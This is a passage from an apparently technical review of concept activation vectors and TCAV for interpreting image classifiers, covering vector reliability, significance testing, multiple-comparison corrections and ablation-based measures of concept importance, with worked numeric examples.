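| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Pattern-based | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
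| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

With new backgrounds, ordinary CAVs did little better than guessing, and pattern-based vectors did slightly worse than that. Part of the drop may be because pasted images look unnatural. The outline-trained vectors lost only about four points on the same kind of images, so pasting probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though their accuracy was lower to begin with. More training images helped the ordinary CAVs but not the pattern-based ones, because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

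The other two measures need a point of comparison. A segmentation score of 0.16 would be poor for a building that fills the image but reasonable for a cat in the corner. Augmentation robustness was above 0.9 for every kind of vector, but a random vector would also score close to 1, because in a space with that many dimensions almost any change to the image is nearly perpendicular to a random direction. High robustness therefore matters only if the vector also detects the concept.

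### Entanglement, layers and position

Sometimes the network itself links two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also represents another concept. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of artificial shapes, varying how strongly colour and shape were linked. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors showed a small positive similarity, and it was in this network that "red" got its misleadingly high score. When red and triangles always appeared together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

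Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions. The vector for "red" therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green", so a network that responds only to the absence of blue could produce a positive score for red.

Nicolson and colleagues found a more worrying case in a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They made CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the comparison set, the CAVs' accuracy was only 50–65%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised it to 60–75%, but then concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The vector for "regular vascular structures", for instance, had a positive similarity only to the vector for "irregular vascular structures". This is probably because both vectors were trained against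 the same comparison images, so they shared whatever set those images apart.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though many of the scores looked good. These scores agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant images, as a doctor would expect. A reader who judged the explanation by its medical plausibility would have accepted it.

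The layer matters too. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a push along one vector in an early layer can match a push along another vector in a later layer, for every image, only if the computation in between has a special form that real networks are unlikely to have. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. To see how often this affects the conclusion, they checked whether each TCAV score was above or below the average for random vectors, and calculated

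$$\text{consistency} = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

where $p$ is the share of layers above that average. If three layers out of four are above it, consistency is 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for ResNet-50, so the layers usually agreed. But 23% and 14% of the results were at 0.5 or below. In one case "cross" had a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the linear classifiers detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in both.

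A CAV can also depend on position, since it normally has separate weights for each part of the image. If the stripes in the example images are all on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. This can be useful when the class itself depends on position. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", left-hand stripes scored high, while the scores for right-hand stripes often did not differ reliably from those of random vectors. Position dependence is a problem when it is unintended, as in the skin photographs, where the vector for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made that vector more accurate.

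### The same concept from two photo collections

If the vector depends on incidental features of the pictures used to make it, a different collection of pictures should give a different vector. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They made CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

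Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the image with the concept higher about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Two random directions in this 512-activation layer would typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so the vectors had very little in common.

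Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images usually show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. They also tested a simpler method, which explains a prediction by the labelled objects in the image. "Dog" became one of the main concepts for cornfields when they used Pascal, but not when they used ADE20k. They recommend choosing example images that resemble the network's training data.

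The vectors may also differ because they came from linear classifiers, which may have cancelled different distractors in each collection even if the concept changed the activations in the same way. Comparing the differences between averages would help to tell the two causes apart. In either case, the name "rock" did not determine the direction, and a user with only one collection would have had no sign of this.

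### Replacing photographs with generated pictures

Text-to-image models can also supply concept images, and Astolfi and colleagues measured how well these images can replace photographs. They chose 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and paired each with a relevant ImageNet class, such as "striped" with "zebra". They generated 200 pictures per concept with each of three models, Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1, and used 3,860 real images for comparison. They computed concept vectors in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. Their main results use Visual-TCAV, which computes each vector as the difference between average activations and also measures the size of a concept's contribution.

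The average cosine similarity between vectors from generated and real pictures was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Similarity varied widely between concepts. It was 0.70–0.82 for "guitarist" but only 0.16–0.31 for "cast iron". The wording of the prompts may partly explain the low scores. The prompt for textures included "a realistic close-up", which is the same bias as in the worked example.

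The generated pictures were also less varied. Astolfi and colleagues split the pictures of each concept into two groups, computed a vector from each and compared them. At every group size, the vectors from generated pictures were more similar to each other than those from real ones. The average CLIP similarity within a concept was also higher for generated pictures (0.86–0.91) than for real ones (0.74). So a generated concept can give a very stable vector because the generator produces nearly the same picture each time.

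These differences also affect the explanations. The average difference in Visual-TCAV importance was about 0.04, which is substantial because many of the scores are below 0.1. For "cast iron" and the class "waffle iron", real images gave 0.13 and generated ones 0.03–0.04. Ordinary TCAV scores could change even more. "Woven" scored 0.05 for the class "overskirt" with real images and with Stable Diffusion's, but 0.63 with Flux's and 0.61 with GPT-Image-1's. Although the scores varied a lot between classifiers and layers, a user who relied on Flux alone would probably have reached the opposite conclusion about "woven".

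In the last experiment, GPT-Image-1 edited the class images to remove the concept, for example by taking the grass out of a picture of a golf ball. The concept's importance fell by an average of 0.031 when the vector came from real images, but by only 0.013–0.016 when it came from generated ones. This suggests that vectors from generated images respond less to the concept's presence, though many of them started with lower importance and so had less room to fall.

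To check whether the edits worked, Astolfi and colleagues compared the fall in importance with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put everything in the same order, was 0.656, so concepts whose importance fell more tended to be those whose removal lowered the probability more. Because the calculation used vectors from real images, it supports the editing step and, to some extent, those vectors, but not generated concepts. Clumsy edits could also have inflated the correlation, since an edit that damages the whole picture may lower both importance and probability.

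All three generators used fixed prompts and got no feedback from the classifier, so the results don't show how a generator tuned to a classifier, as in RLPO, would perform. Tuning might bring the vector closer to something the network responds to. But a reward based on the TCAV score doesn't require the pictures to keep matching their prompt, so tuning could also move them further from the named concept. If the explanation consists only of the pictures, a mismatch with real photographs is not a failure, because RLPO is meant to find the network's own concepts. But a user who sums up the pictures as "stripes" is making a claim about real stripes, so the test has to include them.

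### Checks to report with a concept vector

A study that labels a concept vector "stripes" should report how well the linear classifier does on new striped images from the same source and, separately, on striped images from other contexts. If the original examples were close-ups of fabric, the second set could show flags, awnings and fences from a distance. Averaging the two results can hide the fact that the vector fails on everything except fabric.

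The comparison images need as much care as the concept images. Hard negatives are images that share everything with the concept images except the concept. For stripes, these could be plain fabric at the same distance, spotted fabric, or a brown horse on the grassland where zebras stand. The false positives from *Probing the Probes* are an easy way to find more, since running the linear classifier identifies them. Someone still has to look at them to learn what the vector responds to and to remove any that do contain stripes. Some should go into the training set and others should be kept for testing.

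The study should then build the vector again from a second source of images and report the cosine similarity between the two vectors and the TCAV scores for each, in more than one layer. For generated concepts, the second source should be photographs, or at least images from another generator. As a baseline, the study should also report the similarity between two vectors built from separate halves of the same source, which shows how much they differ from random sampling alone. If the similarity is 0.9 between the halves but 0.55 between the two sources, the source is affecting the vector. If the TCAV scores also indicate opposite effects, the study can report a result for each set of pictures but not for "stripes" in general.

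## Whether chance or search could produce the score

Even a vector that represents stripes well can get a high TCAV score by chance, because the score depends on which pictures the user happened to collect. Trying many concepts and reporting the one with the highest score makes a high score by chance more likely. Statistical tests can account for both problems, but only if they reproduce how the pictures were collected and how the reported concept was chosen.

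### The test in the paper and the test in the code

Kim and colleagues recommend training the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time. This produces 500 TCAV scores for one concept. A t-test then divides the distance between their average and 0.5 by the uncertainty of that average:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{r}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $r$ is the number of runs. If the true average were 0.5, a $t$ above about 2 or below about $-2$ would occur less than 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold as a precaution.

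The code they released instead compares the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs, each of which separates one set of random images from another. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out this mismatch in a footnote in *Best of both worlds*. They asked the method's developers about it and then followed the code. Nicolson and colleagues also compare against random vectors.

The paper's test and the code's test often have the same reference value. If both random sets come from the same pool, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so random CAVs average 0.5. The average is lower in a layer where some sensitivities are exactly zero, because TCAV counts zero as "not positive". If this happens for 20% of the class's images, random CAVs average 0.4, and so does a concept with no effect. The paper's test, which compares scores with 0.5, would report that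 concept as a reliable negative influence. The code's test, which compares them with the scores of random CAVs, would not.

The versions also differ in how they treat the spread of scores. Scores from random CAVs can vary widely, and a test against a fixed 0.5 does not account for this.

### Fifty random photographs that pass the test

The scatter is greatest in a linear layer such as the last block of InceptionV3. The gradient there is the same vector $w$ for every image, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. For a CAV trained on two random sets, both scores are equally likely, because swapping the sets changes one score to the other. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

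Suppose a concept scores 1 in all ten of its runs, while ten random CAVs score 1 five times and 0 five times. A t-test comparing the concept's scores with a fixed 0.5 gives an infinite $t$, because those scores have no spread. Comparing them with the random CAVs' scores instead gives a $t$ of 3.0 and a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the concept has no effect) of about 0.015.

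Neither version deals with a more serious problem, which is that the random images change from run to run but the concept images usually stay the same. Suppose someone picks 50 random photographs, calls them a concept and compares them with 50 fresh random images in each of 500 runs. If the CAV is the difference between the two averages, then in a linear layer a run scores 1 whenever the average of the 50 photographs lies further along $w$ than the average of that run's random images. If the photographs happen to lie further along than 84% of such batches, about 84% of the runs score 1, which gives a mean of about 0.84 and a $t$ of about 21.

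The 50 photographs are themselves a random batch, so they are equally likely to fall at any rank among such batches. Their mean score is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and 84% is as likely as any other value. With 500 runs, any mean outside roughly 0.456 to 0.544 is significant at the 5% level, so these meaningless photographs would pass about 91% of the time. Comparing them with 500 random CAVs lowers this only to about 88%.

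The 500 runs measure how much the result depends on the random images, but they provide almost no information about how much it depends on the 50 concept photographs. Measuring that requires changing the concept photographs too. A user with 150 striped pictures could split them into three separate sets of 50 and check whether each set gives a similar result.

### Shuffling the labels

Schrouff and colleagues propose a test that would catch most sets of this kind. It starts from the CAV's accuracy, before any TCAV score:

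1. Draw a new sample from the concept and comparison images, allowing repeats, and train a CAV on it.
2. Shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the same images and train another CAV. Do this ten times.
3. Repeat the first two steps for 100 samples.
4. Count how often a CAV with shuffled labels sorts unseen images at least as well as the CAV with the real labels.

If this happens less than 5% of the time, the concept passes. Fifty random photographs would usually fail, because a linear classifier can't learn to recognise unseen members of a group of images that have nothing in common.

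The shuffled CAVs can also provide a null distribution for the sensitivities, which is the range of values expected when there is no real effect. In a linear layer, comparing sensitivities is more useful than comparing TCAV scores, because the scores can only be 0 or 1 while the sensitivities can take any value.

But the accuracy test only shows that the layer encodes whatever the concept images have in common. If the "striped" images were all close-ups of fabric, the concept could pass because the layer encodes fabric. A concept can also pass if the network encodes it but doesn't use it. In one of Schrouff and colleagues' own networks, an irrelevant colour concept passed and then got significant TCAV scores.

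### A reliable score of 0.52

More runs also make small effects significant. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 500 runs,

$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.1/\sqrt{500}} \approx 4.5$$

which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. After ten runs with the same average and standard deviation, $t$ is only 0.6. The concept is no more important in the first case than in the second. A score of 0.52 still means that moving along the vector raises the class score for about half the images and not for the other half. A paper that reports only the concepts that "passed" hides this, so it should give the average score and its spread as well.

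### How many random images are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, so doubling *N* should halve the variance.

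They checked this on several networks, including ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For each *N* from 10 to 300, they trained 50 CAVs and added up the variances of each vector entry across the 50. They then fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to these totals. The last two columns below follow from their curves for one of the middle layers.

| How the CAV is computed | Fitted variance | At *N* = 10 | At *N* = 300 |
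|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The vectors may differ in length between methods, so the rows cannot be compared directly. Within each row, only the difference between averages comes close to the 1/*N* rule over this range. With hinge loss, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe as the default in the original TCAV code, using thirty times as many images lowers the variance by little more than a third. Part of the remaining variance may come from randomness in the training procedure.

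All these figures assume a fixed set of concept images. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) let those images vary too. They calculate that, for a CAV defined as the difference between averages, some variance remains however many random images are used, and its size depends on the number of concept images. A user with 30 pictures of stripes therefore can't remove this variance by downloading more random photographs.

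The TCAV score can stay unstable even when the CAV stabilises. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score levelled off as *N* grew. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of an image's sensitivity, and the score counts only the sign. If many of a class's images are borderline, the score can change a lot even when the sensitivities barely change.

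Averaging the scores of several independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed set of random images into many modest batches to get a stable score, and putting them all into one large batch to get a stable vector. They note that they studied stability, which doesn't settle which method gives the best results.

### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

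Schnoor and colleagues would rather change the vote. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces each image's 0 or 1 with a number in between:

$$\text{vote} = \Phi(\alpha S)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. $S$ is the image's sensitivity, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. A very large $\alpha$ reproduces ordinary TCAV, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives every image a vote of about 0.5.

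They recommend one particular steepness, which they call calibrated. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of an image's sensitivity when the CAV is retrained on new samples of pictures. Setting $\alpha = 1/\tau$ for each image gives a class score of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

for a class with $m$ images. Here are four images with $\tau = 1$, before and after the CAV is retrained. The second and third are borderline, and their sensitivities change sign.

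| Image | First *S* | TCAV vote | Calibrated vote | Second *S* | TCAV vote | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.16 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Class score | | 0.75 | 0.56 | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The ordinary score falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while the calibrated one falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

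A calibrated vote of 0.98 means a 98% probability that the image's sensitivity along the average CAV is positive. The average CAV is the average of the CAVs that repeated sampling from the same picture sources would give. This probability assumes that the sampling noise follows a normal distribution and that every effect size was equally likely before the data were seen.

This probability is easy to misread as importance. Like the ordinary TCAV score, it stays the same if every sensitivity shrinks by the same factor, because $\tau$ shrinks too. With enough pictures, $\tau$ is so small that even a trivial positive sensitivity gets a vote near 1.

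A useless concept can still score far from 0.5 after calibration. When the underlying sensitivity is zero, the calibrated vote is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In a linear layer, all the images get the same vote, so a useless concept's class score is above 0.95 one time in twenty. For a concept chosen in advance, that is an ordinary 5% error rate.

Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to split the pictures into batches. Smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which pull the average score toward 0.5. Under their model, if an image's underlying sensitivity is twice the noise of a CAV trained on all the pictures, its expected vote is 0.98 with a single run on all of them, 0.81 with five batches, and 0.66 with 25. Splitting does reduce the variance, as Wenkmann and Garreau found, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. Two studies of the same network can report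 different scores just because one used smaller batches, so a study should state the batch size next to the score.

An experiment with bird photographs tested ten attributes on ten species, retraining the CAVs 250 times for each setting. A less steep version of α-TCAV closely matched the average of five batches, with lower variance. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so a study that only ranks clearly different concepts would gain little from α-TCAV.

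The same experiment shows how far calibration depends on the CAV. Some attributes are more common in some species, so a CAV for an attribute may partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore made a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The calibrated votes did well against a reference vector made in the usual way, but less well against the species-balanced one. For some versions of the method, the error against the balanced vector grew slightly with more pictures, because the CAV was settling on a direction that partly represented species.

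### Twenty useless concepts

All of this assumes that the user tests one concept, chosen in advance. Suppose the user instead tries 20 concepts that have no effect, at the 5% level, and that the tests are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With 100 meaningless concepts, the chance that at least one passes the test is over 99%. Raw scores in a linear layer are even worse, since with only five meaningless picture sets there is a 97% chance that at least one scores a perfect 1. RLPO, which uses the score as its reward, starts with 20 seed prompts for each class and keeps generating new pictures from them.

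In a well-known neuroscience study from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. The paper adds that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the more candidates a method searches, the more likely it is to return a false one.

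One remedy is to divide the images before the search starts, using one part for the search and the other only for the final test. If 20 useless concepts each have a 5% chance of passing in each part, the chance that any of them passes both is about 5%. When a generator produces the concepts, the final test should use new class photographs and new random images. The generator should also draw new pictures of the chosen concept, because the search may have kept the old ones only because they scored well by chance.

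Held-out images only rule out luck specific to one set of images. A search can also find pictures that reliably raise the class score even though nothing like them occurs in the photographs the network normally classifies, and those pictures will score high on new images too. Someone can also deliberately alter the concept images to make TCAV give a misleading result, and none of these tests protects against that.

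The other standard remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 concepts needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This limits the chance of even one false pass to at most 5%. Kim and colleagues use this correction with a divisor of 2, regardless of how many concepts they test.

A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing results that are false. To do this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are larger than 0.05, the first three concepts pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

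*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) controls the same rate using knockoffs. A knockoff is a decoy variable that behaves like a real one but carries no extra information about the outcome, so the number of decoys a method selects indicates how many of its other selections are false. The method applies to classifiers that convert an image into concepts and then predict the class from them. An ordinary network has no concept step, but a user could still add decoy picture sets to a TCAV search.

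Every correction must account for all the concepts the user tried, including those dropped, as well as the layers and classes. This is hard with an adaptive search, where each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, so held-out images are usually the simpler choice. A correction also works only if the original p-values are valid. The 50 random photographs, which passed the ordinary t-test 91% of the time, would still pass about 87% of the time at the threshold of 0.0025.

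### Running the search on a randomised network

Another way to allow for the search is to repeat all of it on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018 for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) describes its two forms. One replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. *SUNY* (2023) applies the first form to its own saliency maps. Under its rule, maps fail if they stay similar after the weights have changed greatly, because they then can't be a reliable account of what the network does.

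At least one concept method has been tested this way. *CRAFT* (2022) ran its concept extraction on a ResNet-50 with random weights and reports that the concepts differed drastically from those of trained networks. For the class "chain saw", the random network's three most relevant concepts mainly reflected colour. This is good evidence that the extracted concepts depend on what the network has learned. It doesn't show how high a concept can score in a random network, which users who rely on TCAV scores also need to know.

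To find out, the user could make several copies of the network with different random weights and run the complete search on each, with the same seed prompts, number of steps and stopping rule. The best score from each copy goes into the null distribution. If $K$ is the number of copies and $b$ is the number whose best score equals or beats the real network's, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{K + 1}$$

With 19 copies and no ties, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The test doesn't require counting candidates, because each copy had the same opportunity to score well by chance.

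Comparing the real network with random copies would not work well with raw TCAV scores that reach 1.0. In a linear layer, half of all random directions score 1, so a search on a random copy would soon find one. Every copy would then tie with the real network, and $p$ would be 1. A better comparison would use a quantity whose maximum is not so easily reached, such as the size of the sensitivity relative to its noise.

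The choice of layers to randomise also matters. Even a random network passes on some information about colour and texture, so a CAV for "striped" may still sort pictures fairly well. Randomising only the layers after the one being tested gives a sharper comparison, because it changes only how the network uses that layer's activations. The activations stay the same, and so does the CAV for any fixed set of pictures. If "striped" scores just as high in these copies, its score reflects what the layer encodes rather than how the trained network uses it.

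For a generator such as RLPO, a network trained on shuffled labels would be a harder comparison. Its training would not link stripes to the label "zebra". But the seed prompts come from the photographs, so the search would still start from "stripes" and "mud" and could return equally sensible pictures, in which case a reader could detect the problem only from the scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a formal test of this kind for linear classifiers trained on activations. The test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper still describes beating a randomised network as a low bar. A trained network that recognises zebras by how close the camera was could easily pass the test. If all the striped pictures were close-ups, the user would then wrongly report that the network relied on stripes.

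## Removing a concept from the network's activations

A TCAV score describes only the effect of a tiny step along the CAV, even when the score is significant against every null distribution. Ablation makes a larger change by removing the concept's direction from the activations. The size of the resulting change in the class score can show that one concept matters more than another. However, the rest of the network may then receive activations unlike any it has processed before.

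### Subtracting the concept

To ablate a concept, the user takes an image's activations $a$, subtracts the part that lies along the CAV $v$, and runs the rest of the network, $h$, on what is left:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{effect} = h(a) - h(a')$$

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, derive the formula by requiring $a'$ to be the closest activation to $a$ that has no component along $v$. The procedure therefore removes the concept while changing the activation as little as possible.

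A class score can be sensitive to a concept that contributed nothing to it. Suppose the score is $2a_1 + a_2$ and the concept lies along $a_1$. An image with activations (0, 4) scores 4, and an image with activations (3, 1) scores 7. The conceptual sensitivity is 2 for both, so they count equally toward the TCAV score. Removing the concept leaves the first image's activations and score unchanged, but it turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) and lowers the second image's score from 7 to 1. The first image could be a zebra so far away that its stripes have blurred. Visible stripes would raise its score, but they contributed nothing to the score of 4.

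Setting the component to zero isn't the only way to remove a concept. In the worked example at the start, where the CAV was (0.6, 0.8), the random images have an average stripe component of 1.4, and the linear classifier's boundary lies at 3.9. Image D, with activations (4, 4) and a class score of 12, has a stripe component of 5.6. The result of removing it depends on what replaces it:

| New stripe component | New activations | Class score | Fall |
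|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | −2.47 | 14.47 |
| 1.4 (random images) | (1.48, 0.64) | 4.91 | 7.09 |
| 3.9 (boundary) | (2.98, 2.64) | 11.85 | 0.15 |

Setting the concept's value to zero makes D less striped than an ordinary picture, so zero has no special meaning here. Setting it to the boundary, as Schrouff and colleagues do in one of their versions, only makes the linear classifier undecided. The average of the random images is probably the closest of the three to "the same picture without stripes". A study that reports a fall in the class score needs to include what replaced the concept, because that choice can change the result a hundredfold.

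Zeroing can also add a concept. If an image's component along $v$ is −2, changing it to zero moves the image's activations toward stripes. For concepts that count as present only when their activation is positive, Li and colleagues avoid this by using a formula that doesn't change images without the concept.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues propose a measure that links sensitivity to ablation. Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) starts from a baseline $a'$, which stands for "no information" or "no concept", and follows a straight line from there to the image's activations:

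$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt$$

The part before the integral is how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline. The integral is the average sensitivity between the baseline and the image. With a baseline that has no stripe component, ICS for the blurred zebra at (0, 4) is 0 × 2 = 0, because that image has no stripe component either. For the image at (3, 1), ICS is 3 × 2 = 6. For image D, it is 5.6 × 2.58, or about 14.5, although the sensitivity at D itself is −1.

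These values equal the ablation effects, as they always do when the baseline differs from the image only along $v$, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the network's output. If the baseline is the activations of a black or white image, the path also moves in other directions. ICS then includes only the part of the change that it attributes to $v$, and its value depends on the baseline.

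An irrelevant colour concept had passed the TCAV test in the network that told vertical bars from horizontal ones. The ICS value for colour in this network was near zero. For orientation, the value in terms of predicted probability was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested an ImageNet classifier's "basketball" class. The ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had TCAV scores of 1, while perceived gender scored 0.85 and perceived race 0.91. With ICS, the ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop, and the effects of gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. They warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased, because the linear classifier for race was only 75% accurate, and a vector that represents a concept badly can also produce a small effect.

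They saw this problem when they used few example images for large layers, where some ICS values fell below 0.1%. On the bars, they compared a concept's score in a network that needed it with its score in one that didn't. Cutting the number of images per activation from 30 to 0.1 shrank the gap from 45% to 15%. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence against a concept until the user has shown that the vector is good.

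### Deleting the top concepts, or keeping only those

A method usually ranks several concepts by importance. A necessity test deletes the top-ranked concepts and checks whether the class score falls. A sufficiency test keeps only those concepts and checks whether the score stays high. A concept can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose stripes and mane each have an activation of 5. If the class score is the larger of the two activations, it stays at 5 when either concept is deleted, so each is sufficient alone but neither is necessary. If the class score is the smaller of the two, deleting either concept reduces it to zero, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

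The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues tests whether the whole list of concepts is sufficient, using a small trained network to rebuild the activations from the concepts.

*CRAFT* runs both kinds of test on concepts that it extracts from the activations themselves. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops, and records the activations of each crop at a chosen layer. These go into a table $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

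$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in a crop. Since no entry can be negative, the method represents every crop by adding concepts, never subtracting them. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Suppose the blade's vector is (1, 2), the trunk's is (2, 0), and a crop has activations (5, 4). The factorisation writes these activations as 2 × (1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0). To delete the blade, CRAFT sets its amount to zero, which leaves the trunk's share, (3, 0). Subtracting the component along the blade's direction, as in the ablation formula, would leave (2.4, −1.2). This also removes part of the trunk, because the two vectors are not perpendicular, and it produces a negative activation, which cannot occur in the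 layers CRAFT is designed for.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the class score $Y$. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{average variance of } Y \text{ when every concept except } i \text{ is fixed}}{\text{total variance of } Y}$$

Sobol indices can detect concepts that single deletions miss. In the example where the class score is the larger of stripes and mane, deleting either one has no effect, but each has a Sobol index of 0.6. The random numbers sometimes shrink the mane, and the score then depends on the stripes.

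A deletion curve plots the class score as concepts are removed, most important first. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. On more than 100,000 images, *CRAFT* reports steeper curves when Sobol indices ranked the concepts than when TCAV scores did, and similar results for concepts from other factorisation methods.

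This is decent evidence that TCAV scores are a poor guide to which concepts matter most. But the comparison somewhat favours Sobol indices, since they are computed by shrinking the same amounts that the curves delete. The curves also compare two orderings of the same concepts, so one ordering can score better even if none of the concepts means what its pictures suggest. The rest of the network runs on the rebuilt activations $UW^{\top}$, which only approximate the real ones, so researchers should check how much the rebuilding alone changes the class score before they delete anything.

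### How far the measures agree

The size of an effect depends on how the experimenter changes the activations and which output they record. Li and colleagues tested whether different measures of this effect are repeatable and agree with one another. They either moved the activations a tiny step along the concept or removed the concept (ablation). They then recorded the change in the training loss (a measure of the model's error), the whole output distribution, the score of the correct answer, or the score of the predicted answer. One of the eight combinations was too slow to compute, which left seven measures.

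They applied these to 200 concepts in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons, and the other half came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Six of the seven measures gave consistent results across ten batches of text, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.9, the usual standard. The exception was the change in training loss after a tiny step. Li and colleagues suggest this is because training links the gradient to the loss.

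The remaining measures agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.5. This means that, on average, two measures put about three-quarters of concept pairs in the same order and the rest in the opposite order. Measures that shared an intervention or an output agreed more than the others. If concept A matters more than concept B on one measure, there is a fair chance that another respectable measure would reverse them.

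Li and colleagues also measured readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. Readability correlated only weakly with the faithfulness measures (0.0 to 0.3), so easily understood concepts were not much more likely than obscure ones to affect the output.

All the experiments used language models. Li and colleagues argue that the measures carry over to images because they operate only on activations and outputs. The formulas do carry over, but an image classifier could show more or less agreement.

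### Surrogates that supply the answer

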